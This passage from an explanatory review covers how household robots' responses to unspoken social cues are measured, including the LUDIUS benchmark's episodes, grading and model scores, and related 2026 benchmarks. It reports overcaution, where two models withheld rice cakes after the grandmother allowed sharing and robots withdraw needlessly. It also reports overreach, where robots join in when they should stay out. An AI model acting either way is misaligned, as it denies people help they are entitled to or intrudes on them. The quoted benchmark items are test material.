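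The fourth test is also the slowest. If 30 people each spend five evenings with the robot and it is unwelcome on one evening in five, only 30 of the 150 evenings can be used to measure how often it misses annoyance. If it misses the annoyance on nine of those, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 17% to 48%. So it makes sense to run the simulated tests first and bring in people only for robots that pass.

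### Four measures

*Delay* is the time from the start of a cue to the first change in what the robot does. People generally expect a response within about a second, according to earlier work that *Breaking the 15% Barrier* cites. A robot whose vision-language model needs seven seconds could still meet this expectation by pausing first and then choosing its response. Delay is misleading on its own because it can be measured only when the robot responds. A robot that responds quickly to very loud sighs but misses every other cue might have a short average delay.

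A *missed cue* is one that calls for some kind of deference but doesn't change what the robot does. A robot can respond to every cue and still fail to recognize when it is unwelcome. In the living-room example, the resident gives no cue on 30% of the evenings when the robot is unwelcome, so the robot could still intrude on those evenings.

A *needless withdrawal* is one that the resident didn't want. The last measure, *fit*, is whether the response suits the resident's state. A robot that fetched a tired resident a blanket would have detected the cue but failed on fit.

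The following counts are invented. The resident is annoyed at the robot on 20 of 100 evenings, tired on 20 and changing plans on 20, always with a visible cue, and is content on the other 40. Withdrawing is appropriate only when the resident is annoyed. The last robot in the table withdraws on 12 of those 20 evenings, works quietly on 10 of the 20 when the resident is tired, asks on 13 of the 20 when plans change and carries on during 34 of the 40 when the resident is content.

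| Robot | Missed cues, of 60 | Needless withdrawals, of 80 | Fitting responses, of 100 | Fit, averaged over the four situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every cue | 60 | 0 | 40 | 25% |
| Always withdraws | 0 | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 20 | 25% |
| Responds to cues, with mistakes | 17 | 7 | 69 | 65% |

The robot that always withdraws never misses a cue, but it does no tidying. The robot that always asks scores perfectly on the first two measures, although it questions a contented resident 40 times. Counting only its first response is a little harsh, since the resident's answer may lead it to the right action. A tester could also count the final action and report the number of questions separately.

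The last column averages the four situations equally. Without this step, ignoring every cue would look better the more often the resident was content.

### Too much deference

A robot that withdraws too readily also does harm, because it leaves the work to the resident. The robot can't easily discover this mistake, because it is in another room and can't observe that nobody minded its presence, whereas if it intrudes, the resident may sigh again.

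*LUDIUS*, the household benchmark by Kim and colleagues, counts some excessive caution as failure. In one example, a household rule forbids using the speakers after 10 p.m., and a resident asks for the news at 11:10. The robot should turn on the television with captions and no sound. It fails if it plays the sound or refuses the request. Working quietly around a tired resident is a similar compromise.

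Some models fail by being too cautious. In another episode, Emma wants something filling before an exam. The rice cakes had been set aside for a family ceremony, but her grandmother has since said that everyone may share them. Two of the tested models still kept them from Emma, deferring to a wish her grandmother no longer had.

To catch this in the living room, a tester should include evenings when a cue is present but the robot would be wrong to withdraw. For example, the resident might sigh at a telephone call, or slump in the chair while spilled tea spreads towards the photographs.

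### LUDIUS

*LUDIUS* contains 750 scored episodes in six editions, each set in one simulated week. Three editions, with 150 episodes each, follow an older married couple, an engaged couple and two roommates. The other three, with 100 episodes each, focus on requests that affect several people, safety, and the customs of a family celebrating the Korean New Year. Another 210 unscored episodes provide background, such as a drink preference that matters two days later.

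The household editions cover 15 skills. Two concern cues directly: social signal perception, and engagement and turn signals. Others concern what people mean and know: pragmatics, ambiguous instructions, theory of mind, and memory and personalization. The skills for dealing with people are multi-person requests, joint action, negotiation and persuasion, emotional support, and relationship modelling. The last four are norm compliance, self-model and limits, repair, and proactive intervention. These examples come closest to deference:

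| Skill | Situation | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Social signal perception | A resident smiles and claps as she finishes a wedding favour | Respond to her delight |
| Engagement and turn signals | A resident thanks the robot for the chat and turns away | Reply briefly or say nothing |
| Repair | On its way to clean the bathroom, the robot sees someone inside | Stop before the door, then wait or turn back |
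| Proactive intervention | Two residents pause for three seconds while talking to each other | Stay out of the conversation |

A vision-language model controls the robot. It receives a panoramic still image, the residents' speech as text, and facts remembered from earlier in the week. It then issues commands, such as to speak, move, pick something up or stop. Another language model chooses how the residents react, usually from reactions written in advance.

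#### Grading and scores

Automatic checks of objects, positions and events determine the result of 272 of the 450 household episodes. A language model grades another 129 against a written rubric, and 19 use both methods. The remaining 30 test emotional support, which a language model rates from 1 to 7, with 5 as a pass. On a sample of 50 rubric items, the language model agreed with the majority of three people on 46. One kind of automatic check fails the robot as soon as it moves an object that should stay put, even if it later puts the object back. This check would work well for testing whether the robot leaves the resident's photographs in place.

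The table gives the percentage of episodes each model passed. The first column averages the three household editions.

| Model | Households | Several people | Safety | Customs | All 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.8 | 77 | 78 | 85 | 83.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 84.0 | 71 | 79 | 87 | 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.6 | 71 | 86 | 82 | 80.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78.0 | 63 | 77 | 87 | 77.1 |
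| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.5 | 65 | 70 | 77 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.9 | 62 | 83 | 78 | 75.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 71.1 | 56 | 72 | 72 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.3 | 42 | 56 | 62 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, fine-tuned | 57.8 | 36 | 47 | 54 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.2 | 30 | 48 | 49 | 50.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 41.1 | 12 | 39 | 27 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 36.0 | 18 | 25 | 48 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25.8 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 26.8 |
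| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 13 | 22 | 37 | 24.3 |

A low score doesn't always mean poor social judgement. GPT-4o often wrote a reply without using the command that speaks it aloud, so the resident heard nothing. With the older couple, it aimed at a suitable response in 61% of episodes but passed only 27%. The software around the model also affects scores. In the households, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 46% with a minimal interface and 79.5% with better tools, memory and instructions.

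Six leading models averaged a pass rate somewhere between 68% and 87% on social signal perception, lower than on repair. Proactive intervention was among the weaker skills, and in about 40% of the leading models' failures on it, the robot offered help or joined in when it should have stayed out. For example, most of the leading models brought Emily her cup while she was reading.

#### How much of it depends on an unspoken cue

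Only a small part of *LUDIUS* tests unspoken cues directly. If the 15 skills share each household edition equally, social signal perception and engagement have about 30 episodes each, together 8% of the benchmark. Some other episodes also depend on noticing what somebody is doing, but a model could fail every episode on social signal perception and still score 96% overall.

The words may also reveal the answer. The disappointed resident in the travel example says "Fine. Egypt it is", which sounds disappointed even to a reader who can't see her bowed head. The removal test would give her a neutral posture and the same line to show how much the body contributes. In the 1,920-pixel-wide panorama, a face three metres away is only about 15 pixels wide, so a model would struggle to see downcast eyes.

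Kim and colleagues ran a swap test, but on household rules. In 11 episodes they reversed a rule, for instance by having the robot serve children before elders. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed under the original rule, it also passed under the reversed one. This is good evidence that the models followed the rules they were given and did not just rely on familiar customs. The same method would work for posture.

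The episodes on social signal perception always involve a clearly positive or negative state, which makes them easier to grade. But without neutral evenings, they can't test whether a robot sees distress where there is none. The engagement episodes are better in this respect, because the robot must keep talking while the conversation is open and stop after the closing cues, so a robot that always stayed silent would fail.

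*LUDIUS* can't measure delay properly, since simulated time stops while the model computes. Most episodes last two to four simulated minutes, too short to show annoyance that builds up over ten. Each episode also begins with a history in which the robot has always behaved correctly, so residents never start out irritated by earlier mistakes.

The fine-tuned model's results show why it matters to test with unfamiliar avatars. Training raised the model's overall score from 26.8% to 52.9%, but some of the training episodes used the benchmark's own simulator, skills and scoring. The researchers caution that the gain is not evidence of better social reasoning elsewhere.

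### Other benchmarks of 2026

*UUBench* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests responses to nonverbal behaviour more directly, though not with robots. Nine digital humans (animated characters that hold conversations) responded to 216 clips of people talking. Annotators had marked each speaker's facial behaviour, gaze, head movements, gestures, and sounds such as sighs and laughter. An automated judge rated from −3 to 3 how well each reply met the need behind each kind of cue, with 0 for an ordinary reply that fits.

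All nine systems scored well for the general quality of their replies, between 1.01 and 2.03, but all nine had slightly negative averages for every kind of visual cue, from −0.35 to −0.02. Eight systems had positive averages for sighs and other sounds, but only 20 clips contained any. Pan and colleagues have not yet checked the judge against human ratings. The scores also don't distinguish a system that misread a lowered gaze from one that made no use of the video. The four open-source systems took between 4.9 and 23.3 seconds on average to produce a reply and its animation, far longer than the one second that people expect.

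*Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 403 recordings of real people talking to Jibo, a tabletop robot, some of them at home. Models judge whether the robot made a social error in a given segment. The best of 18 models was right 55% of the time, compared with 77% for human annotators. The models were older, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current systems may do better.

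GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, both with the transcript alone and with images added. It may have made little use of the images, but they may also have contained little that the transcript did not. The annotators relied more on speech than on nonverbal behaviour, and the image-based models received only 15 still frames per segment, which could easily miss a glance.

*RobotEQ* (2026) tests whether models understand the limits of acceptable robot behaviour, and *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) extends this to video. Both test a model's judgements about what a robot should do, but not whether the model acts on those judgements when it controls a robot.
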